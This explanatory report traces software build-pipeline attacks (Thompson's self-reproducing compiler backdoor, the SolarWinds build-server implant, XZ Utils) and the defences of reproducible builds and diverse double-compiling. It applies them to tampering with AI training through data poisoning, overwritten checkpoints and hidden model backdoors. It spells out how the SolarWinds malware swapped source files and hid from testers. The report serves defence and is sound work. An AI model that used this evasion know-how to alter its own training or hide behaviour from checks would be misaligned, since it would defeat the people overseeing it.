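# Software build-pipeline compromises as precedents for tampering with AI model training

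## How code becomes a program and data becomes a model

A build-pipeline compromise is an attack on software while its maker is still producing it. The attacker changes the program before it leaves the maker, who then delivers it to users in an ordinary signed update. Intruders did this through a build server at SolarWinds, a company that sells network-management software, in an attack discovered in 2020. A maintainer of XZ Utils, a small compression tool that most Linux systems include, carried out a similar attack that was discovered in 2024.

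AI developers make models in much the same way that software developers build programs. A long automated process, running on machines that few people control, turns data and code into a file that nobody can read. Someone with access to that process could change how the model behaves for everyone who uses it. Whether the lessons from software carry over depends on how similar the two processes are.

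Programmers write source code, which people can read. An automated process called the build turns source code into the program users install. The build pipeline is the set of machines, scripts, accounts and keys that carry out the build and publish its result. That result is called an artifact, as is the output of a training run.

### One line of code, from edit to update

Suppose a programmer wants a weather program to wait thirty seconds for a reply instead of ten. She changes one number in one file on her laptop and submits the change under her own account. At this point the only check is the login, so the security of the change depends entirely on her, her laptop and her password.

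The next step is code review, in which a second programmer reads the changed lines and approves or rejects them. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), a paper on Google's approach, describes review as a way to keep code correct and readable, so reviewers mostly look for mistakes. Review can still stop crude sabotage. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, gives the example of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange where a contractor submitted a change that redirected funds to the contractor. A second reader could have caught it. A plausible change with a well-hidden flaw is much harder to catch, because the reviewer sees only the edited lines and the author's explanation of them.

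The approved change enters the repository, the shared store that holds every version of the code. Everyone downstream now depends on the security of the server that hosts it, because an attacker who controls that server can skip review. Someone broke into the server of the PHP programming language project and inserted two malicious changes this way.

Repositories commonly label each version with a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. Anyone who has a trustworthy copy of the hash can therefore check a file against it.

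Open-source maintainers often also pack the code into a release tarball, a source archive for people who want to build the program themselves. The tarball's contents may differ from the repository's, and the XZ Utils attacker exploited this. SLSA classes such an archive as a package, not as source, because someone has already made it from something else.

The build server then fetches the code and the libraries that the program depends on, and runs a compiler, which translates source code into machine code. Users now depend on the server, its administrators, the compiler and the developers of every library. Automated tests usually run at this stage, and they would show whether the weather program still works but not normally whether it does something extra. A skilled analyst can work out what a program does from its machine code, but this is slow and hardly anyone does it for a routine release.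 At SolarWinds, the intruders' implant added malicious code during the build, after review had finished.

The maker signs the finished program and sends it out. Ubuntu's *apt-secure* manual page, which documents updates for a popular version of Linux, sets out a real chain:

1. A package maintainer signs an upload with a personal key, and the archive verifies that signature.
2. The archive strips the maintainer's signature off and writes the package's hash into an index file.
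3. It writes the hashes of all the index files into a single Release file and signs that file with the archive's own key.
4. The user's computer checks the signature on the Release file and compares the hashes with what it has downloaded.

When the weather program reaches the user, it no longer carries the maintainer's signature, and the user relies on the archive's. The archive's signature protects against a tampered download server or someone interfering with the network connection. Ubuntu acknowledges that it does not protect against an attacker who takes over the master server or obtains the signing key.

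### What a valid signature proves

Code signing uses two linked keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. To sign a file, the signer's software computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the matching private key produced the signature for this exact file.

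*Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) distinguishes three roles: the developer, who submits the code; the signer, who looks after the keys; and the verifier, which is usually software on the user's machine. The user also needs some reason to believe that the public key belongs to the company it names. A certification authority, an organisation that confirms signers' identities, often vouches for this. Otherwise the key has to reach the user by another reliable route, such as being included with the operating system.

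A valid signature proves that a particular key signed the artifact and that the artifact has not changed since. The US standards institute NIST goes further on its *Digital Signatures* page, describing a signature as assurance that the claimed signatory signed. That holds only while the signatory alone controls the key, and Cooper and colleagues list theft of the private key among the threats to signing systems.

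They also list the signing of malicious code, which requires no theft. A signer can sign whatever file the build server produces, and the signature will be valid. A valid signature is therefore not evidence that the program is harmless, that it matches the code the reviewers read, or that a person looked at the file before signing it.

### From data to a deployed model

A language model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers, and the training pipeline is all the data, code, settings, machines and accounts used to produce them. Most developers publish little about their pipelines, so the best information comes from the few who publish nearly everything. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) documents a Swiss project that released two models, of 8 billion and 70 billion weights, along with their data,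 code and intermediate versions.

Building a model starts with collecting data, mostly from the web, and filtering it. For one large multilingual collection, the builders used a classifier (a smaller model that scores documents) to keep only the top tenth of the text in each of the 100 best-represented languages. Nobody can read trillions of words, so software does most of what a code reviewer does for a program. People still do some of the work. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* gives the example of an employee who labels images for an abuse detector and mislabels some of them, which changes what the detector catches. Doing this on purpose is data poisoning, which means adding or changing training data so that the model learns behaviour its developer did not intend.

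In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) used 7.1 trillion tokens to pretrain another fully open model. They then trained on about 100 billion tokens weighted towards science and reasoning, using different mixtures to train several variants and merging the results into one set of weights.

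While training the model, the cluster (a large group of linked machines) saves checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights, usually with the optimizer state, which is the running information the training software uses to size its next adjustments. If a machine fails, training restarts from the last checkpoint, so anyone who can overwrite that file can alter the model without touching the data or the code.

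A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions until it goes through post-training. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program or a person scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus went through five rounds of post-training, the last to align its behaviour with a published charter. Whoever writes the examples or the scoring rules shapes the model just as someone who edits source code shapes the program. For its Claude models, Anthropic hires crowd workers through outside platforms to choose between answers and to test for safety.

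Developers evaluate the model throughout this process and again before release. They give it test questions and record how it does, though the version they test is not always the version they ship. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic took several of its biological and chemical risk scores from an earlier snapshot without safeguards, because refusals would otherwise have hidden what the model could do. The Apertus team's mismatch was accidental. Their script for converting checkpoints for evaluation silently dropped a setting, and the converted models did worse than the originals.

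Developers deploy a model either by releasing its weights or by running it on their own servers. Anyone who accepts the usage terms can download the Apertus weights, for example, and compute their hash. Users of a closed model can only send it requests, and the responses depend on more than the weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards.

### Where the two processes match

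Chaudhuri and colleagues treat training as a build, with the data, model code and training framework as inputs and the model as the output package. The table extends their comparison to the other steps.

| Software | AI model | Where the match is loose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source code | Training data, training code and settings | Data is far too large for people to read in full |
| Code review | Filters, classifiers and spot checks on data | Software does most of the judging |
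| Repository | Dataset storage | Data can change without a new version number |
| Compiler and libraries | Training framework, such as PyTorch | Close match; the framework is itself ordinary software |
| Build server | Training cluster | A run is long and costly, and staff may intervene in it |
| Program file | Weights | Analysts can take a program apart, but not yet a set of weights to the same degree |
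| Tests before release | Evaluations | Both cover a small share of possible inputs |
| Signed update | Download of weights, or access to a hosted service | Users of a hosted service never hold the artifact |

The rows for the build server and the repository deserve the most caution. A software build typically follows a script from start to finish, and if something looks wrong, the team runs it again. Training is often a series of improvised steps that no central configuration records. Because restarting is so expensive, many training libraries also let staff feed new data or code into a run in progress. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that this gives an attacker more places to get in.

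The Apertus project shows how easily training data can differ from what a team thinks it is using. The team discarded its first 8-billion-parameter run partly because the training text lacked its high-quality English web pages, mathematics and code. The files were scattered across personal directories with no single list of them, and the launch scripts included only some. In a separate incident, captions in an outside image dataset contained fragments of the instructions given to the model that wrote them. Aggregate checks missed these fragments, and the trained model occasionally repeated them. Both problems were accidents, and Xu and colleagues found them because the model got visibly worse or wrote something odd. Someone planting a backdoor, hidden behaviour that stays inactive in ordinary use, would try to avoid such signs.

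### Three questions and two kinds of attacker

Any case of suspected tampering raises three separate questions: whether the source is free of malicious content, whether the artifact came from that source, and who can check.

SLSA makes a similar division between source integrity and build integrity, but its test for source is whether the code reflects what the producer intended. A producer who intends harm can therefore pass, and the specification leaves malicious producers out of its scope. Source is honest in the stricter sense if nobody has hidden anything in it to work against the people who use the result. Code review is meant to detect such hidden code, but it does not check what the build server does afterwards.

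If a build is reproducible, a second build can establish whether the artifact comes from its source. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* defines a build as reproducible if any party with the same source, environment and instructions can recreate a bit-for-bit identical copy. *Reproducible Build*, an entry in the glossary of the software-security foundation OpenSSF, also describes several outside parties rebuilding the program and agreeing on the correct result, so that any differing result can be investigated. If the source itself is malicious, every party will reproduce the same malicious program.

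Checking a build or a training run by repeating it requires access to the original materials. According to SLSA, the owner of closed software must either give the source code to several outsiders, which many owners refuse to do, or pay for independent rebuilding teams in-house. The problem is worse for AI. Liu and colleagues observe that even most models with public weights come without their full data and training recipe, so researchers cannot reproduce them. Anthropic trains on a proprietary mix of data and runs most evaluations itself. Outside testers run some and can study how the model behaves, but they cannot tell from this whether the weights came from the data the company believes it used. Even when a developer publishes everything, an outsider still needs a computing cluster to repeat the training, and a repeated run rarely gives identical weights.

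The attacker may be an insider, who has legitimate access to a project or company and uses it against the others' interests, or an intruder who has taken over an insider's password, key or machine. Either can control a trusted party, meaning a person, account or machine whose output others accept without checking. The records often look the same in both cases; for example, a signature made with a stolen key is as valid as one made by the key's owner.

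Intruders and insiders require different remedies, though. Replacing every password and key may remove an intruder's access, but an insider will receive the new ones. Signed build provenance is a record of which source, instructions and build service produced an artifact. According to SLSA, it deters employees who could lose their jobs, but that threat means little to an intruder in another country. Requiring a second person to approve each change can stop both intruders and insiders, provided that person examines the change. Insiders have an advantage in getting past this review because they know which checks their colleagues skip and can offer a good explanation when someone asks about an odd change.

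## 1984 to 2019: hidden compiler backdoors and the first reproducible builds

Code review protects users only if the program they install matches the source that the reviewers read. In his 1983 Turing Award lecture (published in 1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how to make a compiler break that match without leaving a trace in the source. Nobody demonstrated a way to check a real compiler for this kind of backdoor until more than twenty years later.

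### An Air Force warning from 1974

The idea predates the lecture. Karger and Schell (1974), in *Multics Security Evaluation: Vulnerability Analysis*, tested the security of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. They planted backdoors, then called trap doors, including a small patch to the machine code of a system module. They then learned that Multics programmers were about to change and recompile that module. Recompiling it from the unpatched source would have erased the patch, so they moved it to another module.

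Recompiling from clean source was therefore a defence, but Karger and Schell described how an attacker could get round it. The developers of Multics had written most of its privileged core in the programming language PL/1. A tampered PL/1 compiler could check whether it was compiling part of that core and, if so, add a trap door to the output. Because the compiler was itself a PL/1 program, it could also copy the code that did this into each new version of itself. Karger and Schell estimated that this would cost perhaps five times as much as the attacks they had carried out, a trivial sum for a foreign agent.

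Karger and Schell only proposed the compiler trap door, but they did test whether a manufacturer would unknowingly distribute a trap door. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) recounts how they planted one on the machine at MIT where programmers developed Multics. It was harmless until someone changed a single instruction. Honeywell, the manufacturer, then shipped it to the Pentagon. Nobody found it until about a year after the 1974 report came out, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

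Thompson credited the idea of a hidden compiler backdoor to an "unknown Air Force document". Karger and Schell gave him a copy of their report, and he corrected the citation in a reprint.

### How clean source produced a backdoored login program

Unix programmers wrote their C compiler in C and compiled each new version with an earlier one. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained in three stages how an attacker could exploit this.

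He began with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source. Such a program can store its text as data and print the data twice, once as ordinary code and once as the stored copy. It can also include any amount of extra code, which it copies along with the rest.

Next he showed that a compiled compiler can contain information that is no longer in its source. Suppose programmers want C to accept the symbol `\v` for the vertical tab character. The existing compiler rejects any source that uses `\v`, so they first write the character's number, 11, in the compiler's source and compile it. The resulting compiler accepts `\v`, so they can replace the 11 with `\v` and compile again. The source no longer contains the number, but each new compiler gets it from the compiler used to build it.

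The attack combines the two ideas. The attacker adds two pieces of code to the compiler's source:

1. If the input is the Unix login program, insert a backdoor that also accepts a password the attacker knows.
2. If the input is the compiler's own source, insert both of these pieces of code.

The attacker compiles the altered source once, installs the result as the official compiler and deletes the additions from the source. From then on, the compiler turns the clean login source into a login program with a backdoor, and its own clean source into a compiler with both additions. A reviewer could read all the source code of both programs without finding either addition.

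Thompson's compiler backdoor consists of only 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. He sent the original files, dated 1975, to Russ Cox, a developer of the Go programming language, who ran them in a simulation of early Unix (Cox 2023, *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*). The C code searches the input for one distinctive line of the login program and appends a check for the password `codenih`. It does nothing if a user asks to see the compiler's intermediate text, which keeps the insertion hidden. Cox installed the backdoored compiler, rebuilt both the compiler and the login program from clean source, and logged in as the administrator with Thompson's password.

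Thompson released the backdoored compiler once, by getting another group at Bell Labs to copy it. A bug made the program slightly larger each time it compiled itself, and the group noticed the growth. By Thompson's account, they broke the mechanism without working out what it was. The version Cox ran does not have the bug and stays the same size, so its size would not have alerted them.

Criminals later attacked compilers too. In 2009 researchers discovered Win32.Induc, a virus that altered copies of the Delphi compiler so that they infected every program they compiled.

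Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects against untrusted code, and suggested that trusting the people who wrote it may matter more. He was right for someone who has only the source and one compiler, but a second compiler makes a useful check possible.

### Diverse double-compiling

Henry Spencer, a programmer, proposed in 1998 that a second compiler could expose a backdoor in the first. David A. Wheeler turned the proposal into a tested method called diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and then in a doctoral thesis that Cox calls the definitive reference. The checker needs the compiled program under suspicion, its source, and an independent compiler for the same language. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler's developers used it to compile its own source, the steps are:

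1. Compile the source with the suspect compiler and confirm that the output is identical to the suspect compiler.
2. Compile the same source with the independent compiler. Call the output stage 1.
3. Compile the source once more, this time with stage 1. Call the output stage 2.
4. Compare stage 2 with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

A backdoored compiler can pass step 1, which is meant to confirm that the checker has the right source and settings. If the developers built the suspect compiler with an older version that had different source, the checker uses that older version in step 1 and compiles the older version's source in step 2.

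Stage 1 and the suspect compiler contain different machine code because different compilers produced them. But if both are faithful translations of the same source, they behave the same way, so they should produce identical files when given the same source to compile.

Cox did not run this test on Thompson's compiler, but the file sizes from the simulation show what to expect.

| Step | Clean suspect compiler | Backdoored suspect compiler |
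| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the test | 10,724 bytes | 12,918 bytes |
| 1. Suspect compiles the clean source | Identical copy, 10,724 bytes | Identical copy, 12,918 bytes, because the backdoor reinserts itself |
| 2. Independent compiler compiles the clean source | Different machine code, same behaviour as the suspect | Different machine code, no backdoor |
| 3. Stage 1 compiles the clean source | 10,724 bytes | 10,724 bytes |
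| 4. Comparison | Match | No match |

In the backdoored case, the independent compiler has no code to detect the Unix compiler's source, so it translates that source faithfully. Stage 1 therefore has no backdoor to insert into stage 2, which is 2,194 bytes smaller than the suspect compiler.

Wheeler proved formally that a match shows that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source, provided that certain assumptions hold:

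- The independent compiler, the machine it runs on and the comparison tool contain nothing that would alter this particular result. The compiler can be slow or limited, or even malicious in other respects.
- The independent compiler correctly handles the language of the source, including any non-standard features.
- The compiler under test is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. AI training usually fails this condition.
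- The checker has the exact source and settings that the developers used.

Cox points out that two compilers with the same backdoor would also give a match. An attacker would have to corrupt two unrelated products in the same way to do this. The checker can make this harder by using a compiler much older than the suspect, or one that nobody outside the team has seen. Someone still has to read the source, because a match does not show that it is harmless.

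A mismatch proves only that one of the assumptions is false. Wheeler's first trial, on a small C compiler called tcc, produced a mismatch although he had no reason to suspect tampering. He traced it to a bug in how tcc handled certain small numbers and to two bytes of leftover memory that tcc wrote into its output. After he fixed both, the files matched. He also tried the method on a Lisp compiler that another researcher had backdoored. The files differed, and the extra code plainly searched for a login program. To show that the method worked on large compilers, Wheeler used Intel's compiler to check GCC, the standard compiler on Linux.

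He had hoped to test the copy of GCC that Fedora, a popular version of Linux, supplied to its users. But Fedora had not recorded enough about the original build for him to recreate it, so he built a fresh copy and tested that instead.

### Why two builds of the same source differ

Many other projects probably had the same problem as Fedora. The Reproducible Builds project, which coordinates work on reproducibility, lets a program's authors or distributors decide which artifacts a rebuild must match, normally programs and packages but not logs. They also specify which features of the build environment a rebuilder must copy, such as library versions and compiler settings. The project recommends keeping the list of required features short.

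Getting identical copies sounds easy, since computers are deterministic. In practice, builds take in information that nobody meant to include. Two builds of Cox's backdoored compiler differed in six bytes because the compiler had stored the name of the source file, which was `ccevil.c` in one case and `cc.c` in the other. The project's guide to *Variations in the build environment* lists sixteen causes of such differences, including user names, language settings and random numbers. Three are especially common:

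- **Timestamps.** These are the biggest cause, according to Reproducible Builds' *Timestamps*. Many tools write the current time into their output. Developers can now set a variable called `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` to a fixed date, usually that of the last change to the source, and tools that support it use this date instead of the clock.
- **Build paths.** Compilers record the full location of each source file in their debugging information, so a build in Alice's home directory differs from one in Bob's. Developers of Debian, a large volunteer-run version of Linux, tried to remove the paths and found it too difficult. In 2014 they agreed to build every package in a standard location instead.
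- **File order.** Most filesystems do not guarantee that they will list the files in a directory in the same order each time. If a build combines files in the order it finds them, the result can change.

Reproducible Builds' *Stable order for inputs* includes a typical repair. A build script might collect the files to compile like this:

```
SRCS = $(wildcard *.c)
```

The line selects every file whose name ends in `.c`, but their order can depend on the machine's language settings. Adding a sort that ignores those settings fixes the order:

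```
SRCS = $(sort $(wildcard *.c))
```

Many repairs are about this small, but Debian's contributors had fixed 4,347 reproducibility bugs by May 2026, according to Levsen (2026) in *reproduce.debian.net*.

### Bitcoin, Tor Browser and Debian

In the early 1990s, programmers at the company Cygnus made reproducible builds of the GNU tools, a set of free software that includes GCC. The practice then died out, and according to Reproducible Builds' *History*, the people who revived it didn't learn of Cygnus's work until 2017. Debian contributors suggested the idea in 2000 and again in 2007, but their colleagues showed little interest. A presentation by Reproducible Builds (2023) credited the eventual change to money and Edward Snowden.

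Anyone who tampered with a Bitcoin wallet program could steal its users' coins, so users needed a way to check that their download was genuine. In 2011 developers wrote Gitian, which runs each build inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with the same software every time. Several people could then build a release separately and compare the results.

Tor Browser hides its users' identity and location. After Snowden disclosed the extent of surveillance by the US National Security Agency and its allies in 2013, Mike Perry, one of the browser's developers, became worried about malware that attacks the build process. A single officially signed update could carry such malware to millions of machines. His team adopted Gitian for version 3.0, and the Tor Project's *Deterministic Builds Part Two* explains how Gitian lets anyone produce a byte-for-byte copy of the official release.

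Tor also wanted reproducible builds to reduce the pressure on its own staff. The Tor Project's *Tor at the Reproducible Builds Workshop in Athens 2015* notes that there is less point in pressuring a release engineer to insert a backdoor if outsiders can rebuild the release and compare the results. This is a good argument about tampering on the build machine, which the first outsider to rebuild the release could expose. The argument is weaker for the source code, where an engineer under pressure could still hide a flaw that every rebuild would reproduce.

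Tor Browser showed that one large program could be built reproducibly, but Debian had more than 20,000 packages. About thirty people came to a hastily arranged discussion at Debian's conference in July 2013 and planned to start with five packages. They soon found that they had to fix the tools that all packages share before they could make even one reproducible. A first mass rebuild that September reproduced 24% of 5,240 packages. Automated tests were reproducing 61.4% of 21,448 packages by November 2014, and the figure was 83% by early 2015. Levsen gives 93.9% for the version of Debian released in 2019.

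These percentages come from tests that built each package more than once, deliberately varying conditions such as the time and file order. The tests show that a package can be reproducible, but they did not compare the results with the files users had downloaded. In November 2019, Arch Linux developers released a tool for rebuilding and checking the system's official packages. Debian began comparing rebuilds with its published packages in 2024, and in 2026 it began blocking most new packages that fail.

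### What every rebuilder has in common

Levsen, who has worked on reproducible builds since 2014, acknowledges that building insecure software reproducibly does not make it secure. A match also shows only that the binary corresponds to the source the rebuilder used. The project's definition allows that source to be either a copy of the repository or a packed archive, and the two differed in the XZ Utils attack.

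Rebuilding alone does not stop Thompson's attack either. Every rebuilder copies the same build environment, including the compiler, so if the compiler contains a hidden backdoor, their builds will all contain it and still match. Diverse double-compiling can expose such a compiler, but it requires an independent compiler, which someone must have built with an earlier one, so the checker eventually has to start with a program that did not come from a compiler.

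### Bootstrapping from a tiny seed

Bootstrapping means building a set of tools in stages, using each tool to build the next. Go's developers use a short sequence in which they build each new Go compiler with an earlier release. Anyone can repeat the sequence from Go 1.4, which they wrote in C. Cox argues that this leaves no place for a backdoor that exists only in compiled form, because the Go compiler never has to compile itself. But the first step requires a C compiler, which could have its own backdoor.

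Guix, a system for building and installing software, starts its build chain much earlier, with a seed program of 357 bytes. A commenter in the online discussion *That Time Ken Thompson Wrote a Backdoor into the C Compiler* names Thompson's lecture as one of the developers' motivations. The seed converts pairs of typed hexadecimal digits into machine code, which is enough to build a slightly more capable translator. That translator builds a simple assembler, which converts named instructions into machine code. Later stages produce a basic C compiler, then an old version of GCC and finally a modern one. People can read the source at every stage, and the seed is short enough for a specialist to check each instruction by hand.

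A compiler built this way does not descend from any existing compiler, which makes it a good choice for the independent compiler in Wheeler's test. Developers using the Guix process still have to trust a ready-made copy of Guile, a programming-language interpreter far larger than the seed, and the processor that everything runs on. Thompson warned in 1984 that a backdoor in microcode, the lowest-level instructions inside a processor, would be almost impossible to detect.

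## 2019 to 2020: the SolarWinds build server

In 2013 a Tor Browser developer worried that malware on a build machine could reach users inside an officially signed update. This happened between March and June 2020, when SolarWinds shipped backdoored updates to Orion, software that companies and government agencies use to monitor and manage their networks. Intruders had put a tool on the company's build server that added the backdoor to Orion during compilation. SolarWinds then signed the updates and posted them on its own download site.

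Investigators gave similar names to two separate pieces of malware. SUNSPOT ran on the build server and altered the build to include SUNBURST, a backdoor that ran on customers' machines.

### From first access to the last tampered release

SolarWinds' first public timeline, in *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, began with suspicious activity in September 2019, which Krebs on Security (2021) dates to 4 September. In May 2021 SolarWinds reported an earlier start, saying the intruders had been in its development environment and email for at least nine months before October 2019. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, accordingly dates the breach to as early as January 2019 and names Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service as the intruder. SolarWinds could not establish how the intruders first got in, but it thought the most likely routes were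 an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or tricking an employee.

In October 2019 the intruders altered an Orion release to test whether they could insert code into a build. They added only test code, and SolarWinds sent the release to customers without noticing the change. The tests continued into November, according to TechTarget's *SolarWinds confirms supply chain attack began in 2019*.

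CrowdStrike, a security company that helped with the investigation, dates the recovered copy of the tool to 20 February 2020 in its analysis *SUNSPOT*. The date comes from a timestamp inside the file, which an attacker could fake, but it matches SolarWinds' date for the start of the real insertions. In June 2020 the intruders removed their code from SolarWinds' systems. Customers who had installed the updates still had the backdoor, and SolarWinds did not learn of it until 12 December 2020, fourteen months after the test.

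### 18,000 downloads and about 100 break-ins

Early reports often gave 18,000 as the number of victims. The figure comes from a filing to US regulators, quoted in *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted* (Paganini, 2020). SolarWinds had written to about 33,000 Orion customers and believed fewer than 18,000 of them might have installed a tampered version.

SolarWinds later explained that its figure of 18,000 counted downloads. Some customers who downloaded the update never installed it, and others installed it on servers with no internet connection, where the backdoor could not contact its operators. Using a sample of DNS lookup records, the company estimated that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST.

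The White House gave a slightly higher figure. Fox (2021), *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*, reports that a senior official counted at least nine agencies and about 100 companies at a briefing. That total may include victims the intruders reached by another route, since *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure, and Private Sector*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, mentions other possible ways in.

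By either count, the intruders exploited well under one per cent of the downloads. They could choose their targets because each copy of SUNBURST sent out an encoded form of the victim's network name. Certain replies to that message made a copy shut down permanently. Leaving most customers alone also reduced the chance that one would notice.

### How SUNSPOT swapped one file

A scheduled task started SUNSPOT whenever the build server booted. From CrowdStrike's analysis, it then worked as follows:

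1. Every second, it searched the list of running programs for `MsBuild.exe`, the Microsoft tool that manages compilation.
2. When it found one, it read that program's memory to see which project it was building, and continued only if the project was Orion.
3. It computed the hash of one source file, `InventoryManager.cs`, and compared it with a stored value. It also checked the hash of its own altered version of the file.
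4. If both hashes were right, it saved a copy of the original and put the altered version in its place before the compiler read it.
5. It waited for `MsBuild.exe` to finish, restored the original file and deleted the copy.

The hash checks reduced the risk that a failed build would expose the intruders. If a SolarWinds programmer had edited `InventoryManager.cs` after the intruders prepared their version, that version might no longer have fitted the rest of the code, and the build could have failed. Developers would then have checked the server to find out why. With the check in place, SUNSPOT would leave an edited file alone, and that build would not contain the backdoor. The intruders therefore had to know the current source code, and SolarWinds found that they had copied files that probably contained it.

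The intruders also guarded against compiler warnings, which appear in the build log when code looks questionable. The altered file included instructions to turn warnings off just before their code and on again just after it. The code that launched the backdoor was inside an ordinary Orion function, ran in the background and suppressed any error it caused.

SUNSPOT's operators could stop it safely by leaving a signal on the machine, which made it finish any swap in progress before it quit. Killing it mid-swap could have left a half-altered source file behind. Its name resembled that of a standard Windows program, and it kept an encrypted log disguised as a file from VMware, a maker of virtual-machine software.

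### Why each safeguard passed the update

The swap lasted only as long as the compilation. The table follows the one source file through a tampered build.

| Stage | State of the code | Checks that apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the build | Clean in the repository and on the build server | Code review, scans of the source |
| During compilation | Altered on the build server, clean in the repository | Compiler errors and warnings |
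| After compilation | Clean again on the build server | Any later inspection of the source |
| Finished component | Contains the backdoor in compiled form | Product tests, signing, customers' signature checks |

Even a perfect code review would have found nothing, because the intruders never changed the repository. The Hacker News (2020) reported an early finding by the security company ReversingLabs that someone had directly modified the library's source code. This was a reasonable conclusion from the finished file, because the compiler had compiled altered source. Only an examination of the build server could show that the change was temporary. An analyst who finds a backdoor in an artifact may not be able to tell from the artifact alone at which step someone added it.

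Orion still did everything its developers expected when they tested it. SUNBURST also avoided running where they might see it, as FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) explains. It stayed inactive until its file was at least 12 to 14 days old, with the exact delay chosen at random. It also did not run on SolarWinds' own network, on networks with "test" in their names, or while certain analysis tools were running. A tester who installed a fresh build and watched it for a week would have seen only the normal product. Once active, SUNBURST disguised its messages as data that Orion routinely sends to SolarWinds.

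On 24 March 2020, SolarWinds used its genuine certificate to sign the backdoored component that FireEye later examined. The signing software computed the hash of whatever file the build had produced, and by then the file contained the backdoor. The intruders did not need to steal the signing key because the company's normal process signed the file.

The signature then protected the tampered version. Removing the backdoor from the file on its way to a customer would have invalidated the signature and given the customer's computer reason to reject the clean file.

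A commenter on the Krebs on Security article proposed that the signing system check each file against the repository before signing it. To do this, the signing system would have to rebuild the program from the repository, on a machine outside the intruders' control, and compare the two programs. It could not simply compare the file's hash with the source's, since a compiled program never has the same hash as its source.

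### How FireEye found the backdoor

SolarWinds had earlier chances to find SUNBURST. It has identified two customer-support cases that may have involved the backdoor. SolarWinds investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies, but they did not find the cause. The second case, in November 2020, did not lead to the backdoor's discovery either.

The US Justice Department also raised a suspicion that hackers had got into one of its servers through SolarWinds software, according to a *Wired* investigation excerpted in beSpacific's *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever*. Its investigators pointed to a specific file, but SolarWinds' engineers could not find a vulnerability in their code, and after some weeks the two sides stopped talking. If the engineers were reading source from the repository, their copy did not contain the malicious code.

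FireEye, a security company the intruders had breached, eventually found the backdoor. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told Congress that the discovery began with a minor alert in late November 2020. Someone had registered a second phone to receive login codes for an employee's account. People often do this when they buy a new phone, but this employee had not done it.

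More than 100 FireEye staff worked on the investigation and inspected thousands of computers. The earliest sign of the break-in was on a server running SolarWinds software. The investigators could find nothing wrong with the server, so they took the software apart. In WGBH's *How a cybersecurity firm uncovered the massive computer hack* (2020), Mandia says the SolarWinds update contained over 18,000 files, more than 4,000 of them executable. FireEye's analysts decompiled these programs, translating them back into something like source code, and searched millions of lines.

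FireEye told SolarWinds about the compromise on 12 December and published its findings the next day. FireEye, Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy also triggered a shutdown feature inside SUNBURST, but this did not remove the intruders from networks they had already entered.

Mandia acknowledged to WGBH that most companies could not have done this analysis. In public remarks quoted by The Record, he explained that FireEye tried it after thousands of hours of other forensic work had led the team to suspect SolarWinds. The tampered updates had been available for more than eight months by then, and no check on the software itself had exposed them. They were discovered because of what the intruders did later inside FireEye, a company that was unusually good at detecting intrusions.

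### What an insider on the build server could do

The intruders came from outside SolarWinds but used access that some employees have. CrowdStrike infers that the intruders understood how SolarWinds built Orion before they wrote SUNSPOT. They had spent at least nine months in the company's systems before their first test. An engineer who ran the build server would already have had the login and the source code, and would have known how the build worked.

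An engineer with legitimate access to the build server might not have needed SUNSPOT either, because much of its design served to hide an unauthorized program. The engineer could have changed a build script for one release and changed it back afterwards. A security team looking for intruders might notice an unfamiliar scheduled task or a login from an unusual location, but it would have less reason to question what looked like routine maintenance by the person who usually did it.

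Fear of dismissal or prosecution may deter an insider, but only if reliable records exist, and a machine's administrator can often edit its logs.

The SolarWinds attack shows that control of a single build machine was enough to sabotage the software, without help from the programmers, the reviewers or the holders of the signing key. The administrators of an AI training cluster have comparable power, because they too may be able to change a file after colleagues approve it and before the machine reads it. The attack is not evidence that employees often attempt this kind of sabotage.

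### Whether a second build would have exposed the swap

A second build from the clean repository would have produced a clean copy of `SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll`, the file that contained SUNBURST, and comparing the two builds would have revealed the difference. FireEye had no clean copy for comparison, so it had to search more than 4,000 programs. The same check could have flagged the test code in October 2019, before any customer received the backdoor. The comparison would have worked only under certain conditions.

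Comparing builds from two machines reveals tampering only if the intruders don't control the second machine. The SolarWinds intruders had stolen credentials and long-standing access to the development environment. If the same administrator accounts had worked on both machines, they could have installed SUNSPOT on both, and the two tampered builds would have matched. Using different accounts, and preferably different build software, makes this much harder.

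The second machine must also get its source directly from the repository, because copying the files from the first build server during compilation would have included the altered source file.

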